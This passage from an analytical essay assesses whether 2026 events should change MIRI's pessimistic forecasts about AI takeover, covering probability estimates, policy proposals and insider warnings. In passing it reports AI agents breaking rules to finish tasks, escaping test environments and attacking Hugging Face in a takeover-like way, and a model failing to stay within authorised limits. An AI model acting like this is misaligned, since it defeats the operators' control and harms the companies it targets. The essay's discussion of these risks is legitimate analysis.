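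MIRI's staff could reasonably say they had warned of this, in the story of Sable and in the book's supplement. Soares told Exame that AIs are "learners of tendencies" and don't simply follow instructions. Companies train them on hundreds of millions of hard problems, so they pick up whatever helps, including gathering resources and cheating. He took the summer's incidents as signs of this.

The incidents weaken the optimists' case more than they strengthen MIRI's. OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing what went wrong, which Barnett and his colleagues had found reassuring, evidently hadn't prevented the incidents. But they roughly fit what Christiano had hoped for in 2022, that researchers could learn from failures in systems too weak to take over. The agents failed in public, nobody died, and investigators learned a good deal.

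He was alarmed all the same. In his lectures he argued that the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are the important ones for MIRI's theory. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task is dangerous, but it hasn't shown the fixed, alien goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a superintelligence.

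In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that a visible warning would lead to a sensible response. OpenAI's response to one in 2026 was mixed. In September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This was a setback for the company, and it shows that safety tests can stop a launch. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Whether the delay was sensible or token depends on how thoroughly OpenAI fixed the fault in between.

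### What would raise MIRI's hopes

The encouraging news Soares mentioned to Exame was all political. He cited American export controls on Anthropic's models, a remark by Xi Jinping about not losing control of the technology, and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. He wants the United States and China to treat advanced chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring, and he noted that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis. His estimate of humanity's chances had also moved for political reasons after the Puerto Rico conference, so his hopes do respond to events, though mostly to political ones.

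This makes his headline figure hard to read. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) describes the October interview in which he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50% and added, "I don't think it's inevitable." Suppose he is 95% sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built one. A total of 50% then implies that the chance of anyone building it within ten years is

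0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53

or about 53%. The 95% is a guess, but it shows that someone can be nearly certain alignment will fail and still give a total close to even. If Soares's figure fell to 40% next year, he might have become more hopeful about alignment, or only about Congress.

He told Exame to read the book's title like a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but he said people should stop it before arguing about the odds. This is good advice for passengers and milder than the title, but it doesn't explain how to find out what might prevent an AI catastrophe.

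In the published versions of both interviews, Soares named no technical result that would make him more optimistic. He said that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If so, nobody can learn much from their good behaviour. Restoration Bulletin's *Trusting China at the End of the World* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he "could still be wrong about something" that would make the problem much easier than it looks, but he didn't say what that might be. Critics such as Barnett and colleagues have long complained that MIRI's theory makes no testable predictions.

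Anthropic has done better on this narrow point. Its safety policy defined dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. People can now argue about whether Anthropic has reached that threshold, and Cotra thinks it has. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

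MIRI could do something similar for alignment. For example, it could say how much its confidence would fall if researchers could predict hidden faults from a model's internal workings before anyone had seen the model misbehave, and later tests consistently confirmed their predictions. Such evidence would bear directly on MIRI's worry about concealment.

Little happened in 2026 that should have made MIRI more optimistic. AI progress sped up, agents broke out of their test environments, and a respected critic of MIRI said that none of the known fixes was dependable. A careful, unbiased source would have stayed worried. So MIRI's failure to soften its verdict this year is poor evidence either that it is stubborn or that it would soften the verdict in a year of good news.

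### A daily channel

On 30 June 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a news service by its writers and analysts. According to MIRI's *Announcing*, the service publishes commentary seven days a week, with a daily digest and a podcast. It covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes this range will make readers who have never thought about extinction more willing to engage with the subject. In 2026 MIRI also wrote memos on an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry and on China's willingness to cooperate over AI. MIRI clearly follows new evidence about capabilities and diplomacy closely.

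StopWatch's tagline is "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction." *Against the AI framing multiverse*, a post introducing the service, is open about this frame and about supplying material to people who have their own reasons for stopping the AI race. It also promises that the writers will try to call out bad arguments and shoddy evidence. They will keep that promise most convincingly by correcting arguments on their own side. A daily publication with that tagline would be an awkward place to report that alignment was going well, which makes it a little harder for MIRI to change its mind.

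### Vassar and the charge of bad faith

Michael Vassar, who was president of MIRI around 2010, put the risk of doom by 2050 in the tens of percent when he appeared on Doom Debates in 2026. The podcast's host, Liron Shapira, is trying to make the public more afraid of AI. Vassar has long thought the danger was spread fairly evenly over the century, though somewhat concentrated between 2030 and 2045. He also distinguished sudden extinction from humans losing any meaningful part in decisions, and he considers the latter the default outcome in most of the world.

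So he is worried by most people's standards, and he objects only mildly to the idea of a pause. But he called the people who campaign for one "bad people". He thinks they turn to politics out of weakness and cowardice, and he claimed that nobody calling for international cooperation on AI believes that doing so makes human survival more likely.

MIRI's record doesn't fit that last claim. Bourgon had openly said the policy campaign was unlikely to succeed, and people can sincerely pursue a plan they think will probably fail. Vassar knew MIRI's founders well, but he led the organisation more than a decade before the campaign began. He also judged the characters of the campaign's supporters instead of giving evidence about what they believe.

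*Chuyên gia an toàn AI ngừng tiết kiệm hưu trí*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, makes the more ordinary accusation that Soares spreads fear. It notes that alarm has brought him and Yudkowsky media attention, book contracts and access to politicians. They did gain these things, mostly after they had reached their verdict. The article also complains that remote dangers distract people from harms AI already causes, such as fraud against the elderly, but this complaint is weaker now that AI agents have started attacking companies.

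### Warnings from people who profit from AI

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. President Trump disagreed, as did Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip maker Nvidia.

Amodei's call for a slowdown is better evidence of danger than another warning from MIRI, because a company that profits from faster AI loses something by asking for slower AI. But a slowdown that binds everyone hurts a leading company much less than stopping alone, and might even protect its lead, which weakens the evidence. The call hadn't obviously slowed Anthropic by October, when METR still estimated its pace at twice the old rate. The claim that AI is speeding up research also suits a company selling shares. Outsiders should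 therefore give more weight to what the labs' leaders say about danger than to what they say about their own speed.

Some employees made larger sacrifices to give their warnings. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Philbrick, 2026, *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*), and later pledged to give away his equity. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz describes a growing number of insiders speaking out that October, another resignation, and the firing of three OpenAI safety employees. He thought opponents were mostly answering these warnings by attacking the motives of anyone connected with AI safety.

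The insiders' worry matches only part of MIRI's verdict, because their statements leave room for success. Calling something a gamble implies that it might be won, and Amodei's proposal to let safety work catch up makes sense only if catching up is possible. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people could lose control of a self-improving AI, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as strongly believing that a good outcome is possible if the industry leaves its default path.

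Christiano comes closest to MIRI's position. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies, and he wanted development to slow immediately. He and MIRI now differ much less on what to do next year than they did in 2022.

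They remain far apart on the odds. Currier (2025) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article in which the reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him, when they first met, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. A 50% chance of doom means even odds, and 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1, so moving from the first to the second would take evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if doom is coming as if it isn't. Nothing that happened in 2026 provides evidence nearly that strong. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, though, since a takeover might leave people alive.

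Christiano isn't fully independent either, given his long history with MIRI. Mowshowitz remarked that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. He too already had a view when he considered this year's evidence. Wang came from a data-labelling business and is probably less influenced by MIRI's ideas, but he has far more to lose if governments decide that his "default path" has no safe alternative.
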